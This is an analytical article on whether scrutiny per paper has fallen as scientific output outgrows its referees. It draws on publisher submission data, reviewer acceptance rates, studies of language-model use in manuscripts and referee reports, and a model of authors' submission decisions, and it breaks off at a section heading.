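# How much scrutiny each paper gets as research output outgrows its reviewers and readers

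## What scrutiny a paper gets, and how fast output has grown

Researchers publish their findings as papers, and doctors, engineers, officials and other researchers in the field rely on them. Hardly any of these readers repeat the work first. They trust that someone competent has checked it for mistakes. Some of that checking happens before publication, in peer review, when a journal or conference asks outside experts to assess a manuscript. Some happens later, when people read the paper, build on it or redo the experiment. All of it takes time from experts, who are mostly the same people who write the papers.

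The number of papers published each year grew through most of the twentieth century, and has grown faster since 2016. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers have also had language models (AI systems that write and edit text) to help prepare manuscripts. Editors report that they struggle to find reviewers, and researchers say they cannot keep up with their reading. It is harder than these complaints suggest to establish how much scrutiny has declined, and at which stage between the first draft and the repeated experiment.

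### Where someone could catch an error

In a hypothetical case, a team reports that a drug lowers blood pressure in mice. The drug does nothing, but a spreadsheet error put some untreated mice with low readings in the treated group.

The team may first post its manuscript on a preprint server, a public archive for papers that no journal has yet accepted. arXiv serves mainly physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv serves biology. Moderators, many of them volunteer academics, screen each submission before it appears. They check that it is research and is in the right category, and they can reject nonsense or blatant plagiarism. They do not judge whether the result is right, and they let the mouse paper through.

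Next the team sends the paper to a journal. An editor decides whether to send it to outside experts or reject it immediately, which is called desk rejection. Most editors are academics who do the job alongside their own research for little or no money, though some large journals employ full-time staff. Moreno (2026), an editor at the *Journal of Complex Networks*, writes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that a submission must be technically sound and also make a clear advance that would interest the journal's community. So the editor mostly judges whether the paper fits the journal and seems important. The editor may notice that a method plainly cannot support the claim, but has no reason to suspect a bad row in a spreadsheet.

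The editor then invites referees, usually two or three specialists. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers act as referees and editors "almost always for free". Their reading is probably the closest that many papers will ever get. A referee can question the design, the statistics and the step from evidence to conclusion, and can ask for further experiments. But she sees only what the authors chose to write down. Unless they have shared the raw data and she opens the file, she cannot see errors such as mislabelled mice. Moreno acknowledges that peer review has never guaranteed a correct result. He says it exposes claims and methods to informed criticism before they enter the certified literature, but that under sustained pressure the criticism gets shallower, and reports dwell on presentation and miss weak assumptions. Journals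 can measure delay but have no comparable measure of lost depth, which Moreno thinks may be more damaging.

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), whose estimate Moreno cites, put the time spent on refereeing in 2020 at more than 100 million hours. Kovanis and colleagues (2016), whom he also cites, found that 20% of researchers in biomedicine did between 69% and 94% of the reviews, even though the pool of possible reviewers could exceed demand under several of their assumptions. Moreno warns that this result covers only one domain, but it shows how referees can be scarce even when there are enough qualified people.

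After a paper is published, nobody is assigned to check it. Readers find it through its title or a search engine, and their employers pay for the time they spend reading it as part of their general work. Many will read only the abstract, but an attentive reader of a drug study might notice that the effect is suspiciously large compared with those of similar drugs, and write to the journal.

A few readers use the finding in their own work. Another laboratory gives the drug to rats, or a company plans a trial around it. This is downstream use, meaning later work or practice that depends on the finding and may fail if the finding is wrong. If the rats show no benefit, the second laboratory knows there is a problem but can't tell whether the cause is its own procedure, the difference between rats and mice, or the original paper. If later work cites the finding only in passing, in an introduction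 or a list of examples, it won't fail when the finding is wrong, so the error goes unnoticed.

Replication, if it happens at all, comes last. Someone deliberately repeats the experiment or reanalyzes the original data. Any funding comes from research grants and salaries, and repeating an experiment can cost about as much as running it the first time. In the mouse case, a new experiment would show no effect but wouldn't explain why the original found one. A reanalysis would reproduce the error if it only reran the original code on the original spreadsheet, but would expose it in an afternoon if it went back to the cage records.

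### Scrutiny per paper, and checks

Scrutiny here means expert attention that could reveal an error in a paper, whether it comes from a moderator, editor, referee, reader, user or replicator. Scrutiny per paper is the total hours of that attention divided by the number of papers. If the number of papers grows by a fraction *g* and attention grows by a fraction *h*, scrutiny per paper changes by a factor of (1 + *h*)/(1 + *g*). For example, if the number of papers grows by 47%, scrutiny per paper falls by 32% if attention stays the same and by 18% if attention grows by 20%.

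Nobody measures *A* directly. Researchers who study peer review use proxies such as the number of scientists, the days between submission and acceptance, or the share of review invitations that people accept, which has been falling. The ratio is also an average, so it doesn't show the large differences in attention between papers. If one paper gets ten hours and another gets none, the average is five hours each.

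A check is an independent test of a finding, such as rerunning the analysis, repeating the experiment or verifying a proof. Reading or citing a paper does not count, so a celebrated result may have thousands of readers and still be unchecked. If an obscure theorem has only three readers, but one of them rewrites the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step, the theorem has been tested more strictly than almost anything in a famous journal.

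### Published articles and submissions

Hanson and colleagues counted about 1.92 million articles for 2016 and 2.82 million for 2022, a 47% rise, in journals that appear in both Scopus and Web of Science, the two large commercial indexes of the scientific literature. They put growth at about 5.6% a year, but their totals imply roughly 6.6% over six years (5.6% would fit seven). Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), whom Moreno cites for the long run, found an average of about 4% a year, which would have added some 27% in the same period. Recent growth was therefore fast by historical standards, but not fundamentally different. The literature doubles in about 18 years at 4% annual growth and in about 11 years at 6.6%.

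Five publishers (MDPI, Elsevier, Frontiers, Springer and Wiley) account for more than 70% of the increase, and MDPI alone for about 27%. MDPI charges authors a fee for each article it publishes, and in 2022 it published nearly twelve times as many as in 2016. About 88% of its articles appeared in special issues, collections that guest editors often handle, and the average time from submission to acceptance was 37 days. The average was above 130 days at the seven publishers in the sample that made little use of special issues or for which Hanson and colleagues lacked usable data on them.

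This matters for scrutiny per paper because the added papers did not all get the average amount of review. Turnaround time is a poor measure of the hours referees spend, and a publisher can save weeks by sending reminders promptly. But Hanson and colleagues also found that turnaround times at MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi varied less and less from article to article. A paper that needs a new experiment ought to take longer than one that needs a clearer paragraph, and efficient administration does not easily explain why that difference would shrink.

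Submissions are a better measure of editors' and referees' load than published articles, because editors and referees also spend time on manuscripts that are never published. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gives yearly totals from arXiv and from the annual reports of the two largest publishing groups it discusses. RELX, which owns Elsevier, gives investors growth rates twice a year, most recently in its *First half results 2025 transcript* (2025) and *Half Year Results 2026* (2026).

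| What the source counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to Elsevier (Achim) | 2024 to 2025 | 3.5 million to over 4.2 million, about 20% |
| Submissions to Springer Nature (Achim) | 2024 to 2025 | up more than 30%, to 3.1 million |
| Submissions to arXiv (Achim) | 2024 to 2025 | 248,823 to 284,486, or 14.3% |
| Submissions to Elsevier (RELX) | first half of 2025, on a year earlier | over 20% |
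| Articles Elsevier published (RELX) | first half of 2025, on a year earlier | 10% |
| Submissions to Elsevier (RELX) | first half of 2026, on a year earlier | over 20% |
| Articles Elsevier published (RELX) | first half of 2026, on a year earlier | 7% |

Submissions to Elsevier rose by at least 44% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, calculated by chaining the half-year figures, while articles published rose by about 18%. Articles published per submission therefore fell by at least 18%, partly because papers take time to review. Erik Engstrom, chief executive of RELX, presented this to investors in July 2026 as deliberate selectivity, a description that suits a publisher. Whatever the reason, editors and referees now handle more manuscripts for each one published.

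Engstrom attributed the surge to more researchers, more research spending and tools that make researchers more productive. He added that authors worried about research integrity may be moving to publishers with a longer history. If so, part of Elsevier's growth comes from authors switching publishers, and the total for all publishers has grown more slowly. He expected Elsevier's growth to slow to low double digits on average, compared with the company's old rule of thumb of high single digits.

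### What the totals leave uncertain

Submission totals count a manuscript again each time its authors try another journal. If every journal accepts one manuscript in three and authors keep trying until they succeed, each manuscript produces three submissions on average. If journals accept only one in four, the average rises to four, and submissions grow by a third even though nobody has written an extra paper. Falling acceptance rates at Elsevier probably inflate the figures in this way, but nobody outside the publishers can calculate by how much. Adding the Elsevier and Springer Nature totals together would also count some manuscripts twice.

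A repeat submission still adds to the workload of editors and referees. Moreno points out that the earlier reports are often lost when a paper moves to another journal, so new referees repeat an assessment that others have already made. Submission counts therefore overstate how much research there is, but they reflect more accurately how much refereeing it requires.

Counts of published articles have a different weakness, which is that they depend on which journals an index covers. When an index adds a journal, all of that journal's articles are added to the count. Hanson and colleagues counted only journals in both indexes, which excludes much of the fringe and makes their total conservative but does not remove the problem. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) offers Italy and Spain as plausible national examples. After reforms of research assessment, researchers there moved towards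 the international English-language journals that the indexes cover, so their measured output could rise without a matching rise in the work they did.

The most contestable number is the count of scientists. Hanson and colleagues say that article growth outpaced "the limited growth—if any" in practising scientists, and the claim that scrutiny per paper has fallen rests heavily on this. Their main evidence is the number of people who complete PhDs each year in 37 OECD countries, with data up to 2020. But even if that number stays flat, the workforce can grow for years if more people enter than leave. They report the same pattern in UNESCO figures on researchers per million inhabitants, which they had to project forward to 2022. Engstrom, however, says that the number of researchers continues to grow, though he gives no figure. The question remains open because, as Leibel explains, there is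 no universal and historically stable identifier for counting researchers.

An increase in the number of authors per paper can also lengthen researchers' CVs without adding any papers to referee. With *P* distinct papers, *N* researchers and *k* authors on the average paper, the average researcher's CV lists (*P* × *k*)/*N* papers. If ten people each write one paper alone, each CV lists one paper. If they write the same ten papers in pairs, the average CV lists two, but there are still only ten papers to referee.

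Leibel tested how much of the apparent rise in productivity comes from this. He matched author records in Scopus and OpenAlex, a free index, and kept only researchers whose publications agreed in both. His main sample has about 91,000 researchers at Western institutions in five fields of science, engineering and health, each followed through their first ten years of publishing. Those who started in 2011–2014 appeared on 22% to 46% more papers than those who started in 1996–1999, depending on the field, and their papers had 39% to 62% more authors. He then divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving first and last authors the largest shares. By this measure, the change in output per person ranged from a 9% fall in life sciences to an 8% rise in chemistry and materials, and the rise disappeared when he varied the database and the counting rule. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*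 (2025) reports that productivity declined after controlling for authorship, by different amounts in different fields.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hanson and colleagues that publication workload per scientist has increased dramatically. If individuals are not producing more, the extra papers must come from additional researchers, who could also serve as referees. Leibel's choice of sample might explain part of the conflict. He left out Asia, where romanised names are hard to tell apart, as well as physics, mathematics and anyone who stopped publishing within ten years, so the growth may have come from people he did not follow. A supporting analysis that included careers of five years showed output per person declining more clearly. Newcomers also write papers before editors think of them as referees, and Leibel notes that careers have shortened as more people enter research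 and soon leave, so a field could gain authors faster than experienced referees. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it. It makes the fall in scrutiny per paper less certain, and perhaps smaller, than the 47% figure alone suggests.

### Output per author after language models

Leibel's cohorts did most of their early publishing before ChatGPT was released. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest evidence on output per author since then, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities.

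Authors did not have to declare their use of a language model, so the team inferred it from abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023 as samples of human writing and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, rewrite them. They compared the two sets to see how word frequencies shift when a model does the writing, then scored later abstracts for signs of that shift. They counted an author as an adopter from the first manuscript whose score passed a threshold. They then compared the adopter's rate of new manuscripts before and after that date with the rate of similar authors who had not adopted. They excluded the core AI fields because output there was already growing rapidly.

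Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The often-quoted range of 24% to 89% comes from splitting authors by name and institution. The increase was smallest (23.7%) for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries posting on arXiv, and largest (89.3%) for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posting on bioRxiv. This pattern makes sense if the models mainly save researchers the work of writing in a second language, and to that extent the extra papers may be sound work that would previously have gone unpublished.

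Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a causal effect. Authors chose whether to adopt. The detector misses people who edit the model's text heavily, and it cannot tell which coauthor used the model. The adoption dates are also a problem, because the study can only count an author as an adopter when they post a manuscript. People post more manuscripts in productive spells, so the recorded date will tend to fall in a period when output was rising for other reasons. The team ran many alternative versions of the analysis, and the association stayed positive in all of them, though its size varied. The figure also doesn't measure the growth of the whole literature. If, say, a quarter of authors adopted and each gained 36%, total output would rise by about 9%, and by less where adopters wrote papers together.

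Their second finding, which concerns editors and referees more directly, relates the complexity of a preprint's abstract to its chance of publication. The team measured complexity with an inverted Flesch Reading Ease score, so that longer sentences and words score higher. For preprints posted from 2023 on, they checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without signs of a language model, as earlier research had found, but with a lower chance among manuscripts with such signs.

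The papers had at most eighteen months to get published, which is a short time, and publication is a rough proxy for quality. The team therefore repeated the test on the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its referee reports even for papers it rejects. Referees' scores showed the same reversal. Two other measures of complexity and a measure of promotional language did too.

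Editors used to be able to read a page of a manuscript and roughly judge the care behind it by how fluent and elaborate the prose was. Without that shortcut, they have to read further into each paper to sort submissions as well as before, even as more arrive. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and referees will instead rely on the author's name and institution, which would undo some of the benefit outsiders have gained from language models.

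The same study has a more hopeful result about readers. It used 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare people who arrived from Microsoft's Bing with those who came from Google, before and after Bing added a GPT-4 chatbot in February 2023. Bing's users turned to books 26.3% more often, and to papers that were slightly newer and less cited. Adopters' own reference lists shifted in the same direction. Attention beyond the famous papers could bring some scrutiny to work that had none, if the people who cite a paper have also read it.

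All these estimates stop at June 2024, when models helped mostly with prose. Later systems can also reason through problems and search the literature at length, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect them to have much larger effects than the effects they measured.

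## Journals: more manuscripts and fewer accepted invitations to review

The many journals that use ScholarOne Manuscripts, a website for submitting and reviewing papers, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Elsevier and Springer Nature report growth in the same range for their own journals.

The ScholarOne figures come from a 2026 guest post, *Is Growth Always Good News?*, by Josh Dahl, who runs the platform for its owner, the software company Silverchair. Silverchair sells journals tools for handling submissions, so it stands to gain from reports of overload. Its data are also unusually broad, since Silverchair (2026) estimates that ScholarOne processes roughly one in four scholarly articles worldwide. Dahl doesn't say whether he counted the same journals in both years. If more journals joined the platform than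 left it, the added journals account for part of the growth.

Submissions grew fastest, in percentage terms, at the smallest journals. Those with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81% more in early 2026, while those with more than 1,500 received 20% more. Large journals still gained more manuscripts, since a journal that used to get 1,500 now gets about 300 more, while one that used to get 14 gets about 11 more. Part of the percentage gap may come from the way Dahl grouped the journals, because small journals' numbers fluctuate and one that fell into the bottom group after a poor 2025 will tend to recover in 2026 anyway. Dahl says the pattern fits both healthy growth in new fields and a wave of low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at journals that can't screen them, and that his data cannot separate the two. Small journals often have part-time editors and hardly any administrative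 staff, so eleven extra manuscripts a quarter may be a lot of work.

### Desk rejections

Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on the platform grew by 72% and all decisions on submissions by 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Together these figures imply that acceptances grew by about 17%. They also imply that referees' work grew more slowly than editors', because desk-rejected manuscripts don't go to referees. Dahl doesn't say what share of all decisions were desk rejections, but if it was 40% in 2022, all other decisions grew by only about 24%.

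Dahl treats desk rejection as a reasonable proxy for poor quality, but editors also desk-reject more papers when they are short of referees. Researchers who surveyed 139 editors of Australian journals report in Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot* (2026) and Bizz Buzz's *Peer review is failing and science pays the price* that some journals now reject potentially valuable manuscripts within their scope because nobody will review them. A rising desk-rejection rate can therefore mean worse papers, scarcer referees or both. The rate has become very high at some journals. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) reports 507 submissions and a 91% desk-rejection rate for the first half of 2026, which leaves about 46 manuscripts for outside experts to read.

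### What it takes to get two reports

The best-known evidence that referees are scarce is the drop in the share of review invitations that people accept, from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. These figures come from Silverchair's latest annual report, as summarized in *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) by NISO, an American standards body for publishers and libraries.

To get two reports, an editor had to send an average of about 4.7 invitations in 2018 (2/0.43) and 9.1 in 2024 (2/0.22). This counts every accepted invitation as a delivered report, although some reviewers accept and don't deliver. An unlucky editor may need to send many more. Of the Australian editors, 55% called finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge, and Bizz Buzz mentions some who sent 30 or more invitations to secure two reviewers.

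Failed invitations also take time. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a total of 407 days for people who decline or never answer. That is about four days per invitation, or 37 days for a manuscript that needs nine invitations, if the editor sends them one at a time. Sending several at once shortens the wait, but the editor may end up with three or four reviewers for a paper that needed two.

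It is less clear that authors wait longer overall. Saver's *Future of peer review* cites the 2026 report as showing that the median time from submission to acceptance rose by 23 days between 2018 and 2025. But Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025), which used data from the same platform up to 2024, reported that average publishing times fell by 6 to 19 days in five broad fields, with the largest single-year drop in 2024. Either 2025 was a remarkably slow year or the company changed its measure.

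On this evidence, the total amount of refereeing on the platform has at least held steady, because NISO says that invitations more than doubled while the acceptance rate halved. For every 100 invitations that editors sent in 2018, people accepted 43. If editors later sent 200, people accepted 44. The figures for invitations and acceptance rates may not cover exactly the same years.

It probably has not kept up with submissions. If the total is near the lower end of that range, there are now fewer reviews per submission than in 2018, though the rise in desk rejections would account for some of the difference. Silverchair's pool of reviewers also grew by 54%, so at the lower end, accepted reviews per person fell by about a third. Individuals may be doing fewer reviews, or the pool may now include many people who rarely review.

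Estimates of total reviewing hours don't show whether referees are spending less time on each report. Nobody logs referees' time, so global figures, such as the 100 million hours for 2020 that Moreno cites, have to be calculated from the number of reviews and an assumed time for each. Such an estimate rises with the number of reviews, but it wouldn't fall if referees began spending three hours on reports that used to take six.

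### Reviewer fatigue

Acceptance rates for review invitations were falling long before language models. The usual explanation is reviewer fatigue, which *Is it becoming harder to secure reviewers for peer review?* (Albert, Gow and colleagues, 2016) attributes to sending ever more requests to the same limited pool of people. If that is the cause, each person should be getting more requests than before.

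Fox, Albert and Vines (2017) tested this in *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals*, using records from six journals in ecology and evolution. At four of them, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. The other two, which had fewer years of data, showed no decline. Künzli and colleagues (2022), whom Achim cites, found a similar fall at two public-health journals.

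But the number of invitations per person had not risen consistently. Editors sent many more invitations in total but spread them over more people, so in every year the median person received one invitation from a given journal. People did seem to tire of repeated invitations. Those invited once by a journal in a year agreed 56% of the time, compared with 40% for those invited six times. Yet among people who received only one invitation in a year, the share who agreed fell about as steeply as it did among everyone invited.

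Fox and colleagues conclude that fatigue is probably not the main cause, and suggest grant writing, administration and resentment of commercial publishers instead. Their evidence is good for these journals but can't rule out fatigue in general, because a researcher who had one request that year from the *Journal of Ecology* may have had ten from journals whose records Fox and colleagues didn't see.

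Some journals have had no trouble finding reviewers. Zupanc (2023), in *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers*, examined records from the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A*, where he is an editor. From 2014 to 2021, its editors sent between 3.0 and 4.1 invitations per submission, with no trend, and at least 95% of the people who agreed to review did so. He thinks editors remember the one manuscript that needed 19 invitations and generalise from it. His data end before ChatGPT was released, and his measure could hide a real change because it divides by all submissions, including those that editors reject without review. If desk rejections rose, the same ratio would mean more invitations for each paper sent out for review.

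Editors write to referees themselves at Zupanc's journal, as they do at the two journals that held steady in the ecology study. At three of the four journals with falling rates, editorial assistants sent the invitations. With so few journals this could be coincidence, and Fox and colleagues point out that the steady ones also published more evolutionary and genetic research. But the pattern fits what reviewers told Silverchair. According to Saver, their most common reason for accepting an invitation, given by 36%, was that they knew the editor who sent it. Silverchair adds that the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and calls this a targeting problem. If so, part of the fall since 2018 comes from editors inviting more people who were unlikely to accept, which wastes time but is little evidence of how much reviewing the community is willing to do.

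### A narrow pool

A related argument is that there are enough referees, but editors look for them in the wrong places. Dhand (2025), chief scientific officer of Springer Nature, makes this argument in *Is there a strain on peer review?* Researchers in Western countries produced over two thirds of the world's citable documents in 2003 and about 40% in 2023, while the total rose from 1.5 million to 4.8 million. She says that editorial boards have barely changed in that time and that editors tend to pick referees from their own region. In the extreme case where Western researchers refereed everything, they would have had about 1.5 papers to referee for every paper they wrote in 2003, and about 2.5 in 2023. Their load relative to their own output would have risen by two thirds even if no one had become less willing to review.

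Silverchair's figures partly support her. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are more likely to accept an invitation than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. The number of reviews grew by 93% in South Asia, 80% in Southeast Asia and 63% in East Asia, and fell by 1.5% in Western Europe and 5.7% in North America, according to the 2025 report.

The same figures show that the search has already widened, and acceptance rates fell anyway. The new reviewers may also become less willing once editors invite them as often as they invite Americans. A larger pool also doesn't help with every paper. Moreno agrees that the shortage is mainly one of distribution, but describes manuscripts that combine network theory, statistical physics and an applied subject, so that no single referee can judge every part with equal authority. There may be few suitable referees anywhere for a paper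 like that. Dhand also claims that the total number of articles shouldn't be a problem in a digital world, which is convenient for a large publisher and doesn't follow from the argument about referees.

Still, a better search for reviewers would probably recover some of the lost reviewing, which is one reason to be careful with the word "crisis". *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) report that draws on 39 interviews, describes peer review as "at a breaking point". Silverchair's report cites much the same evidence of strain but concludes that peer review is still working, though unevenly and inefficiently.

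### One journal's records

Platform totals can't show what kind of manuscript is adding to the load. In *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed 6,957 first submissions to the journal and 10,389 referee reports from January 2021 to February 2026. The reports were the 79% typed into ScholarOne rather than uploaded as PDFs.

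Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The paper calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so about half of that period came after the release. If submissions had already begun to rise in 2023, the increase over the level before ChatGPT was larger than 42%.

To estimate how much of the writing came from AI, the team ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). In an independent test the team cites, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the detector flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts as AI and missed between 0.5% and 4% of texts written by four recent models. The journal's records offer another check, since Pangram rated nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT's release as human, wherever their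 authors worked. Pangram gave the team free credits and technical support, but the company could not easily have arranged that result.

Individual scores are harder to interpret. Because abstracts are so short, a score combines how likely it is that AI was used with how much of the text it wrote. A score of 0.5 could come from an abstract that AI half rewrote or from inconclusive evidence of AI use. The team also checked 230 full manuscripts. High-scoring abstracts usually came with high-scoring text throughout, but some authors with low-scoring abstracts had used AI heavily in the body, so a count based on abstracts misses some AI use.

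Pangram detects AI only in the writing, so a paper passes as human if a researcher has a model run the whole statistical analysis and then writes it up herself. For example, Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to write code, outline sections and improve phrasing, and their own paper scored 8.8%. A study of prose can't measure the risk that authors won't understand what their AI-written code does, a worry that Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, raises in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*.

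The team attributes nearly all of the growth to AI because submissions with little or no AI writing fell while every other group rose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some authors who would have submitted anyway now use a language model, which moves their papers from one group to another without adding any. Even if the extra manuscripts had come only from a growing field, many of their authors would have used AI too.

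A comparison of business schools also supports the claim. Many schools reward publication in the journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used since 2005 to rank them. The team matched 48 schools whose output in those journals rose strongly after 2005 with 48 that had published equally often before then but increased their output less. After ChatGPT, annual submissions to *Organization Science* grew by about 1.2 more per school in the first group than in the second. The extra submissions all showed some AI writing. The difference shrank by a third and became statistically weaker when the team left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. Submissions from schools that chase rankings may have been growing faster anyway, but the result is consistent with easier writing adding the most papers where employers count them.

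### What the editors rejected

Editors turned down most of the heavily AI-written manuscripts before any referee saw them. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| Pangram score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

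Manuscripts that scored above 30% made up 25% of submissions, 33% of desk rejections and 18% of the papers sent to referees. Nearly a third of the papers scoring above 70% that were sent to referees had no recorded outcome, probably because they were still under review. Excluding papers without an outcome changes the last column only slightly, to 3.5% for the highest scores and 12.4% for the lowest.

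When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, those with more AI writing were no longer significantly more likely to be rejected, so the higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the papers worse. The people who rely most on AI may be those whose papers editors would have rejected anyway, or too few authors may have submitted often enough for the comparison to detect a modest effect. The team says it can't distinguish between these explanations, and that the answer makes little difference to the journal's workload.

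Readability fell too. In January 2026 the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on Flesch Reading Ease than in January 2021, after years with little change. The AI-heavy abstracts did better on other measures, with less hedging and more specific detail. How well a paper is written doesn't establish whether its findings are correct.

The editors' decisions come closer to a judgement of scientific quality, but they also reflect other things. Editors at *Organization Science* want a contribution to theory as well as sound work, and they reject most submissions. They also desk-rejected papers more often when all the authors worked outside the main English-speaking countries. The gap was about 32 percentage points after the team adjusted for AI use and readability. Topic, method, framing or bias may explain it. Nobody re-ran the papers' analyses, so the study can't show whether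 the share of submissions with false findings has changed.

### AI in the referee reports

By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's referee reports showed some AI writing. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI for reviewing tasks, most of them without guidance from a publisher. The two figures are compatible because a referee can use a model to summarise a paper without using it to write her report.

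To see how AI changes a report, the team compared reports on the same manuscript and allowed for each referee's usual habits. They counted words that belong to different topics, such as "mechanism" for theory and "sample" for data. Reports with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case. They were also much harder to read, but not measurably longer or shorter, so an editor who judged effort by length would not notice the change. Word counts are a crude measure of what a referee thought about, but these are some evidence for the loss of depth that Moreno worries about. The reduced focus is on data, where a referee might ask about mislabelled mice.

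The team found no sign that AI-heavy reports changed editors' decisions, and suggests that editors ignored them and relied on their own reading or on the other referees. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with fully AI-written reports raising the chance of rejection by 15 percentage points or lowering it by 9. If editors do ignore such reports, a paper with two referees may in effect be reviewed by only one.

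*Organization Science* handled a rise of more than 40% in submissions by recruiting more editors. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, which kept the load per person steady or reduced it. Some deputy editors still handle over 250 manuscripts a year, or about one every working day. They are volunteers, so their extra hours may reduce the time they spend reviewing elsewhere. A less prestigious journal might not be able to recruit 35 more editors.

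Rejection also passes some of the reviewing on to other journals. The team searched for the manuscripts that *Organization Science* had rejected and could not find most of them in print or on a preprint server. It thinks many are under review elsewhere.

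## Two models of peer review when papers become cheap to write

Selective journals never see most of the manuscripts they would reject, because authors send them elsewhere. A rejection can delay publication by months, so an author with doubts about her paper tries an easier journal first. This saves referees a lot of reading, but only while authors expect referees to notice a weak paper. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, *PLOS Biology*, February 2026) models what happens when refereeing becomes less reliable. Achim models how an editor can direct referees to the best work once AI lets weaker researchers produce manuscripts that look just as ambitious.

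### How authors decide whether to submit

Bergstrom and Gross adapt a model of research grants from Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (2024). Their version has one elite journal and a mega-journal that publishes everything else. Each author has one manuscript, and manuscript quality, *θ*, is normally distributed across authors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

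The author can't observe *θ*. Her private estimate of it, *X*, equals *θ* plus a random error with standard deviation *σX*. If she submits, the referees produce a score, *Y*, which equals *θ* plus a separate error with standard deviation *σY*. The journal accepts every paper whose score reaches a threshold, and it has room for a fraction *k* of all the manuscripts the community writes. She loses *c* by submitting, which includes the delay if the journal rejects the paper. Acceptance brings her *v*, the extra reward over publishing in the mega-journal.

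Two conditions determine the outcome. Rank the authors by confidence from 0 to 1, and let *a*(*q*) be the chance of acceptance for the author at rank *q*. The first condition concerns the marginal author, at rank *q̂*:

*v* × *a*(*q̂*) = *c*

Her chance of acceptance times the reward exactly covers the cost of trying. Everyone more confident than she is submits, and everyone less confident goes straight to the mega-journal. The second condition is that the journal fills its pages:

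∫ *a*(*q*) d*q* = *k*, taken from *q̂* to 1

The acceptance chances of all the authors who submit must add up to the number of slots. If they add up to less, the journal lowers its threshold, which draws in more authors until both conditions hold.

Suppose the journal has room for a fifth of all manuscripts (*k* = 0.2), acceptance is worth five times what an author gives up to try (*v*/*c* = 5), and authors' errors in judging their own papers are as large as the spread of quality (*σX* = 1). The marginal author then has a one-in-five chance of acceptance. An author with private sense *x* expects a score of *x*/2, because on average half of her impression is error, and the score varies around that with variance ½ + *σY*². For a one-in-five chance, the threshold must be 0.84 standard deviations above the marginal author's expected score. Only one pair of threshold and marginal author meets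 this condition and also fills the journal. The table shows the result for two levels of referee noise. Two referees' independent scores for the same paper would have a correlation of 0.5 at the lower level and 0.2 at the higher.

| | Referee noise 1 | Referee noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors who submit | 54.6% | 65.5% |
| Share of submissions accepted | 37% | 31% |
| Chance of acceptance, author at the 95th percentile of confidence | 57% | 44% |
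| Chance of acceptance, author at the 40th percentile | 18% | 21% |
| Average quality of accepted papers, relative to the best possible selection | 76% | 56% |

Noisier refereeing hurts strong authors and helps weak ones. When referees were more accurate, the author at the 40th percentile would have had an 18% chance of acceptance, too low to justify submitting. Her chance is now 21%, so she submits. Submissions like hers give referees 20% more manuscripts to read, although nobody has written an extra paper. Authors as a group also lose, because the cost of submitting now uses up about 66% of the total reward from publication, up from 55%. Readers lose too in this example, but Bergstrom and Gross find that in general noisier refereeing can either help or hurt them.

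If everyone submitted and the journal relied on referees alone, the average quality of accepted papers would be 71% of the best possible at the lower noise level and 45% at the higher. When authors screen their own papers before submitting, the first figure rises by five points and the second by eleven.

Adda and Ottaviani used European Research Council grants to test the central prediction that noisier evaluation attracts more applicants. The council used to divide its money among panels within each broad area of research in proportion to applications, and a 2014 reform extended this rule across all areas. When a field's own evaluations were one standard deviation noisier, applications to that field were 0.4 standard deviations higher, which supports the prediction. The effect should be weaker at a journal, because a panel that attracted more applications also got more money, whereas a journal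 with fixed space gets no extra slots.

### What cheaper writing does in this model

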